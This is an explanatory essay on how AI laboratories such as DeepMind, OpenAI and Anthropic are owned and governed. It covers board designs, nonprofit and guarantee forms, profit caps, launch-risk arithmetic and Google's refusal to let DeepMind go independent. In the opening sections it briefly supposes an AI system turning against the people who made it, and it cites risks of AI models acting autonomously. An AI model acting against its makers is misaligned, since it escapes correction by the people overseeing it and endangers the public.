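# Post-capitalist governance of transformative AI: ownership and control between profit, existential risk and social justice

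## What post-capitalist governance of AI means and which problem it is meant to solve

Post-capitalist governance of artificial intelligence (AI) refers to attempts to build an AI company whose shareholders neither collect all the profit nor make the final decision on how much danger to accept. The phrase comes from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of the London AI laboratory DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Mallaby reports that by 2015 Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, wanted a structure that would reconcile profit, existential risk and social justice. The founders later negotiated with Google for independence but did not get it. The American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have tried other structures for much the same reasons.

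These designs are meant for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The usual example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most human intellectual work. If a company builds such a system, the company's internal rules start to matter to people who have never bought its shares or products.

"Post-capitalist" here describes only how a single company is owned and run. In the strictest version, which DeepMind's founders planned, the company hires, spends and competes as intensely as a commercial firm, but it has no shareholders and nobody takes a profit from it. OpenAI and Anthropic follow a looser version, since both raise money from investors who expect a return. Neither version changes the economy around the company, which still rents computers at market prices, pays market salaries and sells to customers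 who mostly want to make money.

Political theorists use "post-capitalist" more broadly, for a change in ownership across the whole economy. Paul Mason, in *Postcapitalism* (2015), argued that information goods, which cost almost nothing to copy, undermine prices and private property, and that cooperative production outside the market could grow in their place. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams called for full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income, so that people would no longer depend on wages. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), wanted ordinary people to control production and investment democratically, and looked for partial examples in existing cooperatives and in cities whose residents help set the budget. An AI laboratory without shareholders would not satisfy any of these writers, because a few directors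 could run it without giving its workers or the public a vote.

### Three demands that pull against each other

Profit is on Suleyman's list because the research is so expensive. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby argued that DeepMind needed too much capital to stay independent, and said Google ended up putting nearly a billion dollars a year into its London research. Based on leaked internal documents, he estimated that OpenAI would need $660bn before breaking even around 2030. Meeting the demand for profit therefore means having enough commercial success to keep a laboratory at the frontier, whoever receives the surplus.

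Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Mallaby described two main ways AI could lead to disaster. Malicious people could use a powerful system, for instance to shut down a country's infrastructure, or the system could turn against the people who made it.

Social justice is the vaguest of the three demands. It can mean giving people who own no part of the company a share of the money, access to the technology or a say in its use. Suleyman came to social justice from outside business. Before DeepMind, he had left Oxford and set up a helpline for distressed young Muslims.

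Profit and safety conflict over how long to test a finished model before release. TIME's reporting on Anthropic described a clear economic advantage in having the best model on the market for longer, while each extra week of testing gives researchers more confidence that the launch would be safe. A company that tests for three more months loses sales to its rivals during that time.

Safety and justice conflict over access to AI. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. A clinic in a poor country can then use a system it could never afford to rent, and the developer can no longer decide who uses it. Mallaby, at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that releasing such models should be banned because no one can recall a downloaded copy or stop its new holder from removing the safeguards. A ban would make misuse harder, but it would also leave the technology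 under the control of a few rich firms.

The conflict between profit and justice is easiest to see in jobs. An employer may pay up to the amount it saves in wages for a system that replaces staff, so the product that harms workers most may be the one that sells best. At the same event, an audience member said that Oracle had just laid off 30,000 people and would put the money into AI. A laboratory could refuse to sell systems for replacing workers, or could pay the people who lose their jobs, but either choice would leave less money for research. A company could also satisfy two of the demands at the expense of the third. For example, a careful monopolist might be both safe and very profitable while everyone else grew poorer.

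### Who decides and who gets paid

Owning a company usually combines control rights and cash-flow rights, and an ordinary share carries some of each. Control rights are the power to decide what the company does, mainly through votes and board seats. Cash-flow rights are the claim on its profits and on what is left after a sale or liquidation. Weiss (2026) similarly separates control rights from economic rights when examining the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic.

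The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore explained why control is valuable apart from the money. They began by observing that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee and write down everything that may happen. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) explains that when a contract cannot specify what the parties should do, it must specify who has the right to decide. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) called this the residual right of control and virtually defined ownership as holding it. How someone gets paid is a separate matter in their theory.

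Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrates the point with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two firms sign a long contract on the quantity, quality and price of coal. Ten years later, they discover that ash content matters and that the contract does not cover it. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn. The mine's owner may keep supplying it or demand a high price for switching, and the plant has no good alternative supplier. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, the plant's owner could have ordered cleaner coal and dismissed a manager who refused.

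An AI company's founders can write into its charter that it will launch only safe systems, but nobody in 2015 could have listed the tests a model should pass ten years later. The meaning of "safe" is therefore left open, like ash content in a coal contract, and whoever holds the residual rights will decide it later.

Investors want those rights because a share of future profit protects them poorly, Hart points out, if the manager can pay herself a large salary, hold on to her job too long or follow a strategy they dislike. Votes let them step in. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton that Hart describes, a manager's private benefits include the satisfaction of pursuing a vision for the company, and a manager with full control may pursue it at the investors' expense. An AI founder who turns down a lucrative launch for humanity's sake can look much the same to an investor. Fried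 and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, see a built-in conflict of this kind at OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice. Separating the two bundles may therefore lead investors without votes to ask for better terms or decline to invest.

A contract can also transfer control when circumstances change. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, whose study of venture capital contracts Hart cites, found that investors often gain votes or board seats if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. A contract could conceivably hand control to a safety body once a model becomes dangerous, but a court would find it much harder to verify danger than earnings.

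Shareholders delegate control of a company to a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, which in an ordinary company mostly mean serving the shareholders' interests. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This widens what directors may consider but does not by itself change who can replace them. If shareholders elect the board, they may still replace a director who they think gives the public purpose too much weight.

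A parent company owns another company, its subsidiary, and normally appoints the subsidiary's board. Grossman and Hart thought that an owner cannot commit itself to intervene selectively, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify in advance. On this view, a parent cannot bind itself to intervene only in commercial matters and leave safety to its subsidiary. Hart later took a similar position for the United States government in a tax case against Wells Fargo, arguing that a subsidiary under its parent's total control was equivalent to a division of the parent. The government won. By this reasoning, an AI laboratory inside a for-profit parent may have its own name, board and ethics committee and still be a department of the parent. A spin-out, which makes the laboratory a separate company with its own board, changes that only if the parent also gives up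 its votes.

### A launch that pays its owners and costs the world

Suppose a company worth $2tn is deciding whether to launch a new system. The launch would earn the owners $20bn but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $100tn of harm, roughly a year of the world's economic output. Limited liability protects shareholders from claims beyond what they have invested, so they can lose at most the company's $2tn value.

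The owners' expected loss is one thousandth of $2tn, or $2bn. They gain $20bn from the launch, so it is worth $18bn to them on average. The expected harm to the world, owners included, is one thousandth of $100tn, or $100bn. After subtracting the owners' $20bn gain, the launch leaves the world $80bn worse off on average. The owners can profit from going ahead even if nobody is malicious or badly informed and everyone agrees on the odds.

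A decision-maker who counts a gain *G* and a possible loss *L* will launch as long as the probability of disaster is below *G/L*. The owners stand to gain $20bn or lose $2tn, so their limit is 1 in 100. For the world, the gain is also $20bn but the possible loss is $100tn, which lowers the limit to 1 in 5,000. Shareholders would therefore approve launches with a risk between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100, which the world should refuse. Making the company pay for the damage would not solve this problem, since a firm worth $2tn cannot pay a bill of $100tn.

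If a profit cap lets the owners keep only a quarter of all gains and a quarter of the company's value, and a charity receives the rest, their gain from the launch falls to $5bn and their expected loss to $0.5bn. They are less tempted to launch, but they still do because their gain exceeds their expected loss.

| Who decides, and under what rule | Gain counted | Expected loss counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
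| Shareholders, no cap | $20bn | $2bn | Launch (+$18bn) |
| Shareholders who keep a quarter | $5bn | $0.5bn | Launch (+$4.5bn) |
| A body that must count everyone's losses | $20bn | $100bn | No launch (−$80bn) |

Real caps work a little differently. In a capped-profit company, investors' returns stop at a set multiple of what they invested. Investors who have already reached the cap gain nothing from another launch and would rather not risk what they hold, so they would vote against this one. But they would vote just as readily against a launch the world ought to welcome, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, because they don't take the $100tn into account.

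The expected harm enters the decision only if the person deciding is responsible for counting it. Even then, the result depends on that person's judgement. A safety board that put the risk at 1 in 10,000 would estimate the expected harm at $10bn and approve the launch. The board would also need honest information from staff and enough authority to enforce a refusal. Changing who controls the decision can change whether a launch goes ahead, whereas a cap on profit mostly changes the size of the payout.

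### The founders' argument

The case for redesigning the company runs in four steps:

1. Shareholders will give too little weight to catastrophe.
2. Governments will act too late to correct them.
3. A company's structure changes the decisions it makes.
4. So the structure should change first, before the dangerous systems exist.

The launch example supports the claim about shareholders, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar point. He told TIME that markets handle many things well but leave out "externalities", costs that fall on outsiders, and he included the risks of AI models acting autonomously among them. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, in an article reviewed on Jotwell, argues that conventional corporate governance is ill-equipped for existential risk because the pursuit of profit conflicts with society's goals.

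However, shareholders often own other things. If the owners in the example also held $50tn of assets that the catastrophe would destroy, their expected loss would rise to $52bn and they would vote no. The claim would therefore fail if widely diversified funds held most of the votes and cast them with their whole portfolios in mind. Fear of death might not restrain large shareholders. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a person who valued her own life at $10m would count a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying as a $10,000 loss. She would expect to gain more than that from the launch if she held more than about $1.1m of the company's shares.

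The record of government action that Mallaby described at the Council on Foreign Relations is thin. At Hassabis's suggestion, Britain held an international AI safety conference at Bletchley Park in late 2023 and invited China. The conference started a conversation but, in Mallaby's judgement, produced no concrete result, though Britain, the United States and a few other countries set up safety institutes. A binding rule would weaken the founders' case if it were in force before the systems it covers and let officials stop a launch. So would a government that acted quickly after a first, smaller accident.

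The claim that structure changes decisions has the most research behind it, but the findings are mixed. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied private prisons, whose contracts with the state cover food and health care in detail but leave gaps on the use of force and the quality of guards. An owner who keeps the savings has reason to hire cheap, unskilled guards, and they cite some evidence of more violence in private prisons than in public ones. Ownership therefore seems to matter, but Hart doubts that turning the operator into a nonprofit would fully solve the problem, because its managers could still pay themselves the savings as salaries.

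A nonprofit is legally barred from paying its surplus to the people who control it, a rule known as the non-distribution constraint. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, offers a theory of why such organisations often do well without shareholders to monitor the managers: a shared purpose can partly replace that monitoring. In *Control Without Ownership*, however, Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2026) find that nonprofit hospitals in the United States have relatively weak governance and tie decision-makers' rewards less closely to the organisation's goals than for-profit firms do.

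The claim would be weaker if companies with different structures made the same choices under the same pressure, or if a structure made matters worse. Fried and Reiter think the second may have happened in 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026), they write that the episode nearly wiped out the investors and may well have left OpenAI less safe. Hart's theory allows for this outcome, because buying the coal mine is not worth much if its manager is indispensable. Likewise, controlling a laboratory's computers and patents does not give control over researchers who can leave.

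Even if all this is true, the conclusion follows only if changing one company makes the world safer, and a rival can always launch what the reformed company holds back. Mallaby argued that if one or two laboratories are safe and the other eight are not, global safety has not improved. In a conversation published by Persuasion, he observed that each of the leading laboratories began with the idea of being safer than the last, OpenAI in answer to DeepMind and then Anthropic in answer to OpenAI. Each attempt at a safer company also added a competitor. Tallarita, as quoted by Board Agenda, accepts that good corporate governance can help for a transitional period but not that it can replace public regulation of catastrophic risk in the long run. He and the founders disagree about how long that period lasts, since the founders were betting that it would last until AGI arrived.

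## The global interest company: outside directors and no shareholders

DeepMind's founders wanted a company with no shareholders, partly controlled by outside directors, which they called a global interest company. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that the founders did not think a single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a summary of Olson's article, they suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit.

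The plan changed over time. Mallaby describes a nine-seat board in one version and, by 2017, a separate research company connected to Google only by a technology licence. Suleyman's account in *The Coming Wave* (2023) differs from Mallaby's on who would have supervised whom.

### Nine directors and five votes

Mallaby calls the nine-seat version the 3-3-3 board. Three directors would come from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (the holding company that has owned Google since 2015) and three from outside both. If a simple majority of all nine decides, a motion needs five votes. Suppose Alphabet's three directors want to launch a new system:

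| DeepMind's three | The three independents | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | All for | 6–3 | Launch |
| Against | Two for, one against | 5–4 | Launch |
| Against | One for, two against | 4–5 | No launch |
| Against | One for, one against, one absent | 4–4 | No launch |
| For | All against | 6–3 | Launch |

If DeepMind and Alphabet had disagreed, either side could have won by persuading two of the independent directors, but if they had agreed, they would not have needed any independent votes. A laboratory that wants to be first and a parent company that wants the revenue may well agree on a launch. The board would therefore have protected DeepMind from Alphabet better than it protected the public from both.

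Independent directors could stop such a launch if it needed the consent of a committee they sat on. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discuss a mandatory board committee on security and safety for AI start-ups, but a committee can block a launch only if the company's rules give it that power. The effect of a tied board vote depends on the default rule. A tie stops the launch if the board has to approve it, but lets it go ahead if the laboratory may launch anything the board has not forbidden.

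The outcome of disputes between DeepMind and Alphabet depends heavily on who chooses the independent directors. Suppose each independent, judging separately, has a 70% chance of siding with DeepMind. All three will do so 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two will do so 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so DeepMind wins 78.4% of disputes. If Alphabet fills one of the independent seats with someone who always takes its side, DeepMind needs both of the others, and its chance of winning falls to 49%. If Alphabet fills two seats this way, it has five votes and always wins.

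Alphabet could also lose a vote and still get its way, because it funded DeepMind. DeepMind (2018) reported a loss of £302m for 2017. If the board voted 6–3 to hold back a product, Alphabet could approve a smaller budget the following year, provide fewer computers or move the project to another part of Google. It also had power over the staff, because other Alphabet companies employed the people who worked for DeepMind in 2021, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2022). Directors who know this may vote to launch the product even if nobody threatens them. A long-term funding commitment would relieve the pressure, provided that Alphabet could not withdraw it after losing a vote.

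Alphabet could also replace or restructure the board if it kept its shares in DeepMind. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority and rewrite the company's articles, its internal rulebook, by a three-quarters majority. A parent that owns all the shares has both majorities. It could promise in a separate contract not to interfere with the nine seats, but the contract would have to cover every way around that promise.

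In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman recalls a stronger arrangement, with a fully independent board of trustees in addition to the directors who would run the company. He wanted the public to see some of the trustees' reasoning. DeepMind and Alphabet could not have combined to outvote the outsiders on any matter reserved for this board. The trustees' power would have depended on how many matters were reserved for them and whether these included the budget.

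DeepMind ended up with something closer to the opposite of what it had sought. Singh (2021) reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that after Alphabet called off the talks, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

### A company with no shares

To avoid having a parent with all the votes, the founders chose a structure without shares. A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders, who each promise a small sum, often £1, towards its debts if it fails. Members can vote on directors and on changes to the articles, but they have no shares to sell. Warwick Business School warns that in a company limited by shares, one large holder can bias decisions towards its own returns, and a hostile buyer can take over. Nobody can take over a company limited by guarantee by buying shares, although a rival can still hire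 its staff.

A company limited by guarantee has no shareholders, but it may still pay profits to its members unless its articles forbid it. The founders' charter would therefore also have needed the non-distribution constraint that binds nonprofits. A company under this constraint may earn a profit and pay its directors reasonable salaries, but it must spend what is left on its stated purpose or save it for later.

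The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known explanation for the constraint in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Someone who pays a relief organisation to feed hungry people overseas cannot easily check that the food arrives, so a firm with owners could deliver less than it promised and keep the difference. Managers of a nonprofit gain less from cheating because they cannot take the savings as profit, so donors have more reason to trust them. Hansmann called the problem contract failure, meaning that buyers cannot judge what they are getting well enough for an ordinary contract to protect them.

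Safety testing has the same problem. The public cannot tell whether a laboratory tested its model thoroughly or in a hurry, and if the laboratory has owners, they could keep the money saved by hurrying. However, the constraint addresses only financial motives. A founder who wants to build AGI first, out of curiosity or for fame, has the same reason to rush with or without shareholders. Hart's worry about nonprofit prisons also applies here, since managers may turn savings into higher salaries. Hansmann also recognised that nonprofits have trouble raising capital because they cannot offer investors a share of the profits.

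The founders could already have chosen a charity or a community interest company under British law, or a PBC under American law. Britain introduced the community interest company in 2005 for businesses with a social purpose.

| Form | Shares | Where a surplus can go | Who outside the board can enforce the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global interest company | None | Back into the charter's purposes | The members, and anyone else the charter names |
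| Charity (England and Wales) | Normally none | Charitable purposes | The Charity Commission and the courts |
| Community interest company | Optional | The community, with dividends of at most 35% of distributable profits | A dedicated regulator |
| PBC | Yes | Shareholders, with no fixed limit | Mainly shareholders |

A charity would have offered the strictest protection but caused the most difficulty. Its purposes must be exclusively charitable, and any private benefit must be incidental. Scientific research can qualify if the public gets the results, but licensing the most valuable results to Google would be hard to defend. The Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, a register entry for an AI charity, defines trustees as the people who control a charity's work and management on behalf of its beneficiaries. Trustees normally serve without pay, so founders who wanted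 both a board seat and a salary would have needed special authority.

The community interest company comes closer to the global interest company. Its directors may draw a salary, and it can sell to anyone. An "asset lock" keeps its property for the community if it closes, and its regulator can remove directors in serious cases. To register, it must satisfy the regulator that a reasonable person would consider that its activities benefit the community. An AGI laboratory might pass that test, but the regulator would then have to judge the laboratory's safety decisions, which is very different from its usual work with small local enterprises.

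A charter can also change what directors owe the company. DeepMind's directors affirm in *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement on Alphabet's website, that they intended to promote the company's long-term success. The Act defines success as benefit to the company's members, which for a subsidiary means its parent. If a company exists for some other purpose, the same section requires directors to pursue that purpose instead. Directors of a global interest company could therefore have refused a profitable launch without breaching their duty, and a court could have judged them against the company's written purpose.

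### A licence in place of ownership

In the 2017 version, the founders proposed an AGI research company outside Alphabet, tied to Google only by a licence to use its technology. Under the terms Suleyman describes, Alphabet would have been the main funder and received an exclusive licence in return. The company would have put a large part of its profits into technologies of public value that might take years to pay off, such as carbon capture and nuclear fusion. DeepMind could also have published some of its breakthroughs, as a university laboratory does.

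Under these terms Google would have given up ownership but kept the commercial use of much of what DeepMind invented. The licence would have had to specify what happened when the two sides disagreed about safety. Suppose the research company's board considers a finished system too dangerous to release. If the licence requires the company to hand over all its technology, Google receives the system anyway, and managers who answer to shareholders decide whether to launch it. If the board can withhold anything it considers dangerous, Google is paying for technology it may never get.

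Google and the laboratory would depend on each other much as Hart's power plant and coal mine do, with the laboratory as the mine. Google would be its only large customer, and an exclusive licence would stop the laboratory from selling the same technology to others. If the laboratory cost $1bn a year to run and Google's payments covered $900m of that, Google could force deep cuts by declining to renew. The laboratory would have some leverage too, because Google could not easily buy the same research elsewhere, but the laboratory would run out of cash long before Google did.

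DeepMind's founders had wanted Google to hold no equity, but Google chose to invest when another group of senior researchers left in August 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Jeff Dean, a Google veteran of 27 years, was starting Discovery Loop, a PBC in which Google would be both an investor and the cloud provider. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the new company independent, though it will rent computers from Google, which also holds part of its equity.

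### Pay, dismissal and the meaning of the charter

AI companies usually pay researchers partly in shares, which a global interest company would not have. In April 2026, investors valued Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that has recruited from Google DeepMind, at $5bn (Fortune, 2026). A researcher with a 1% stake would have $50m in shares on paper. To match that, a company without shares would have to promise a similar sum in cash or recruit people who would accept less because they believe in the mission. Some would, but Fortune also describes a wave of prominent researchers leaving Google DeepMind for rivals, despite already having access to Google's money.

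The company could pay cash bonuses, since the non-distribution constraint allows reasonable pay. But bonuses that rise with revenue would give staff much the same reason to launch early as shares do. The company could also pay staff in Google's shares, but they would then gain if Google profited from the licence, and might press for a launch that the board wanted to stop. Bonuses for safety work avoid this problem, but somebody would have to measure safety, and the people who understand the systems best would be measuring their own work.

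Dismissing a director who fails is harder without shareholders. The members have that power in a company limited by guarantee, but in many such companies the directors are the only members, so the board chooses its own successors and judges its own performance. If any five directors on the 3-3-3 board could expel a colleague, DeepMind's three and Alphabet's three could together expel all the independents for being difficult. Requiring seven votes would prevent this, because the two groups have only six, but any three directors could then keep an incompetent colleague in place. Fixed terms would eventually remove such a person. Alternatively, an outside body such as a scientific academy could appoint and dismiss the independents, if it were willing and had no stake of its own.

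The charter raises a similar difficulty because the directors would be the first to interpret it. Suppose it required them to develop AGI safely and for the benefit of humanity. A director who wanted to launch could argue that people would die if new medicines were delayed, while one who wanted to wait could cite the risk of catastrophe, and the text would support both. In English law, a company's articles work as a contract between the company and its members, so a member can sue to enforce them but an outsider generally cannot. If the directors are the only members, hardly anyone has both the right to sue and a reason to do so.

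A unanimous board could go further and change the charter itself. The Companies Act allows a company to "entrench" parts of its articles, so that changing them takes more than the usual three-quarters majority, but all the members acting together can still change them. The founders could have prevented this by making an outside person or body a member whose only role was to approve or refuse changes to the charter.

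### How far $5bn would go

The founders sought about $5bn in 2016–17, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1bn. With $5bn, DeepMind could have operated independently of its parent for some time. The money would have covered nearly 13 years of losses at the 2017 level, which was about $390m at that year's exchange rate. It would have lasted five years at the nearly $1bn a year that Google later spent in London, by Mallaby's figure.

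Mallaby estimates that OpenAI needs $660bn before it breaks even around 2030, or $132bn a year if it spends the money evenly over five years. At that rate, $5bn would last two weeks, and donors would have to make 132 pledges the size of Hoffman's every year. OpenAI also pays to run its models for its many customers, a cost that a pure research company could leave to its licensee. But even if research took only a tenth of OpenAI's spending, $5bn would cover less than five months of it.

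Donors could therefore pay to start such a company but not to keep it at the frontier. Most of the money for that would have to come from customers or lenders. Lenders do not need shares, but they must be repaid on schedule, and a laboratory that may cancel its best product for safety reasons is a risky borrower. Equity investors will accept that risk in return for a share of any gains. Ineffable, which could offer equity, raised $1.1bn in its first round, more than Hoffman's whole pledge.

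Suleyman later used a form with shareholders when he co-founded Inflection AI, a PBC, in 2022 with partners including Hoffman. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he described PBCs as a way for AI founders to experiment with incentives and governance. The form let him raise money from investors in a way that a company limited by guarantee could not, though he may have preferred it for other reasons.

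### Sergey Brin's objection to outsiders

Mallaby reports that Sergey Brin, one of Google's two founders, objected to giving outsiders power over AI because he thought their incentives were distorted. He may have meant that outsiders get little credit when a useful product comes out on time, but can win attention by criticising it and will share the blame if it does harm. They would then count the possible loss from a launch, ignore most of the gain, and reject even launches that the world ought to welcome.

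In 2015 DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, with Musk and Hoffman among those attending. By December both men were backing a new competitor, OpenAI. According to Mallaby, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, felt that they had listened to his plans and then used them to double-cross him. The meeting gave Hassabis a reason to be careful about inviting any outsiders.

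The trouble at SpaceX came from a foreseeable conflict of interest. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and, according to Mallaby, still resented losing it to Google. An ordinary test of independence would have excluded him. He was also an adviser rather than a director. Directors on the 3-3-3 board would have had a duty under British law to avoid conflicts of interest and not to exploit the company's information for themselves. Finding candidates would still not have been easy, because the people who know most about frontier AI often have money or ambitions in it.

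The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel is a better test of Brin's objection, since its members were not rivals. DeepMind set up the panel in 2016 to review its work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to patients with acute kidney injury and did not yet use AI. The nine members had broad access to the company, signed no non-disclosure agreements and could commission outside experts at DeepMind's expense. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, the head of the Royal Statistical Society, praised these terms and urged other companies to do the same.

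Mallaby judges the panel's second report harshly. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) began its chapter on DeepMind Health's business model with the public's anger at technology companies and the Facebook and Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which DeepMind had no part. It asked where the profit would come from and whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to break its promises. The criticism reached the press under headlines such as BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018), and an executive at Google could reasonably have questioned why the company was paying for the panel's work.

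The rest of the chapter is milder than its opening. The reviewers wrote that people were likely to suspect a hidden profit motive, but that they themselves did not believe there was one. They noticed that a breast-screening project would use Google's cloud even though DeepMind had promised never to connect patient data to Google accounts or services. They noted that many large companies used Google's cloud for its security and asked DeepMind to explain the promise more clearly, but did not accuse it of breaking its word. They also praised its work with patients and found that it was setting a high standard for making Streams easy to use correctly.

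The panel had not been quick to condemn a year earlier either. In July 2017, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by giving patients' records to DeepMind to test Streams. According to ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*, the deal covered 1.6 million people, and the panel agreed that it was unclear but found no evidence that anyone had breached the contract or the data-sharing agreements. If the panel had wanted attention, it could have taken a much harder line that week.

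The dispute over the hospital contracts was not quite over by the time of the second report, though Mallaby also treats it as long settled. King (2018) announced the results of a legal audit in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* on 13 June 2018, two days before DeepMind replied to the panel. The auditors considered the hospital's use of Streams lawful but called for improvements, and three of their recommendations concerned DeepMind Health.

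The simplest reply to Brin is that criticism was the panel's job. Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that they had looked for people who "could be angry and critical". King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the panel's "robust challenges make us better". A company would naturally say so in public, but DeepMind had asked for criticism before it knew what the reviewers would find.

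Brin's point about incentives still has some merit. The reviewers had worked without pay, and the fee they then proposed was only £6,157 a year, so their main reward was their reputation. They could not block a product or change a budget, which left publishing criticism as almost their only power. People in that position may criticise publicly more often than directors who can settle a matter by a private vote. If so, the panel's conduct is a poor guide to how three independent directors would have behaved on DeepMind's board.

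DeepMind also kept more control over the panel than the reviewers' broad access might suggest. The chair and a company representative would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI, then Suleyman, would make the final decision. Reviewers who wanted to publish anything outside the annual report had to give the company at least five working days' notice. Overseers in this position have a reason to be gentle with the company, the opposite of the distortion that worried Brin.

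The reviewers were right to worry about Alphabet's power over DeepMind Health. They had asked whether a new chief executive or a decision by the owners could end its voluntary commitments, and had urged it to entrench its separation from Alphabet. In November 2018, five months after their report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, a move that also ended the review panel.

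Google tried outside advice again in March 2019, when it announced an eight-member council on the ethics of AI and other advanced technologies. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. The members never met, so there is no evidence of how they would have judged Google's products. The dispute does suggest that choosing people to represent the public can cause conflict among staff before any oversight begins. A global interest company would have had to choose three such representatives.

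Hassabis still wants outside directors, but now he wants them to supervise the whole industry. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he proposed an American standards body with a majority of independent directors. Frontier laboratories would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests to enter the American market. DeepMind and Alphabet together could have outvoted the independent directors on the 3-3-3 board, but insiders could not do so on this one. The proposed body is based on FINRA, a private Wall Street watchdog funded by the firms it oversees.

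## Why Google kept DeepMind: the obstacles inside a for-profit parent

Google negotiated with DeepMind's founders about independence for roughly six years and never granted it. During that time the founders arranged outside funding, told their staff that a separation was coming and obtained a draft deal worth $15bn. They ended with less autonomy than they had at the start. Their bargaining power was greatest before they sold the company, and it shrank as DeepMind's research succeeded.

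### The promises of 2014

Hassabis did not have to sell DeepMind. Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (1843 magazine, 2019) that the company had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600m.

DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. Hodson also described an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. Under it, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, and Google could not take over the intellectual property unilaterally. One of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the board.

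On paper, the agreement already gave the founders a say over AGI, the technology that worried them most. But AGI did not exist, and somebody would have had to decide when a system was advanced enough to count. Until then, Google could reorganise DeepMind as it liked. The agreement did not stop it from absorbing DeepMind Health in 2018, because the Streams app was clearly not AGI. Hodson found that DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice of the change.

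Accounts differ on whether the Ethics Board ever met. TIME reported that it met only once, which fits the 2015 meeting at SpaceX. A person close to the discussions told Olson that it had never convened. Perhaps the people at SpaceX met as advisers rather than as the panel named in the contract. None of these accounts describes the board overruling Google.

### From Alphabet to Aviemore

When Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, ventures outside its main business, such as self-driving cars, became "Other Bets" with more autonomy. DeepMind's founders saw this as a model for loosening their own ties to Google, which led them to request a separate board and legal form.

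By 2016, according to Mallaby, the two sides had a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of a deal's main points. In November Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected. A month earlier he had said at a product launch that computing was moving from a "mobile-first" to an "AI-first" world. An independent DeepMind would have put some of the best AI researchers outside his control just as he was planning Google's products around their field.

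The founders then needed an alternative to Google's money, so they sought $5bn, of which Hoffman pledged $1bn. In June 2017, at a resort in Aviemore in the Scottish Highlands, they told DeepMind's staff about the split, although Google had not yet agreed to it. Olson's sources corroborate Mallaby's account of this announcement. Google answered with a draft marked up to show the passages it wanted to delete or rewrite.

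Talks continued, and under a new term sheet in 2018 Google would provide $15bn over ten years. That deal collapsed too. Suleyman left DeepMind the following year. He had been the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* on the forum LessWrong. In December 2019 he announced that he was joining Google to help shape its AI policy, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google recruits DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to join its AI team* (2019).

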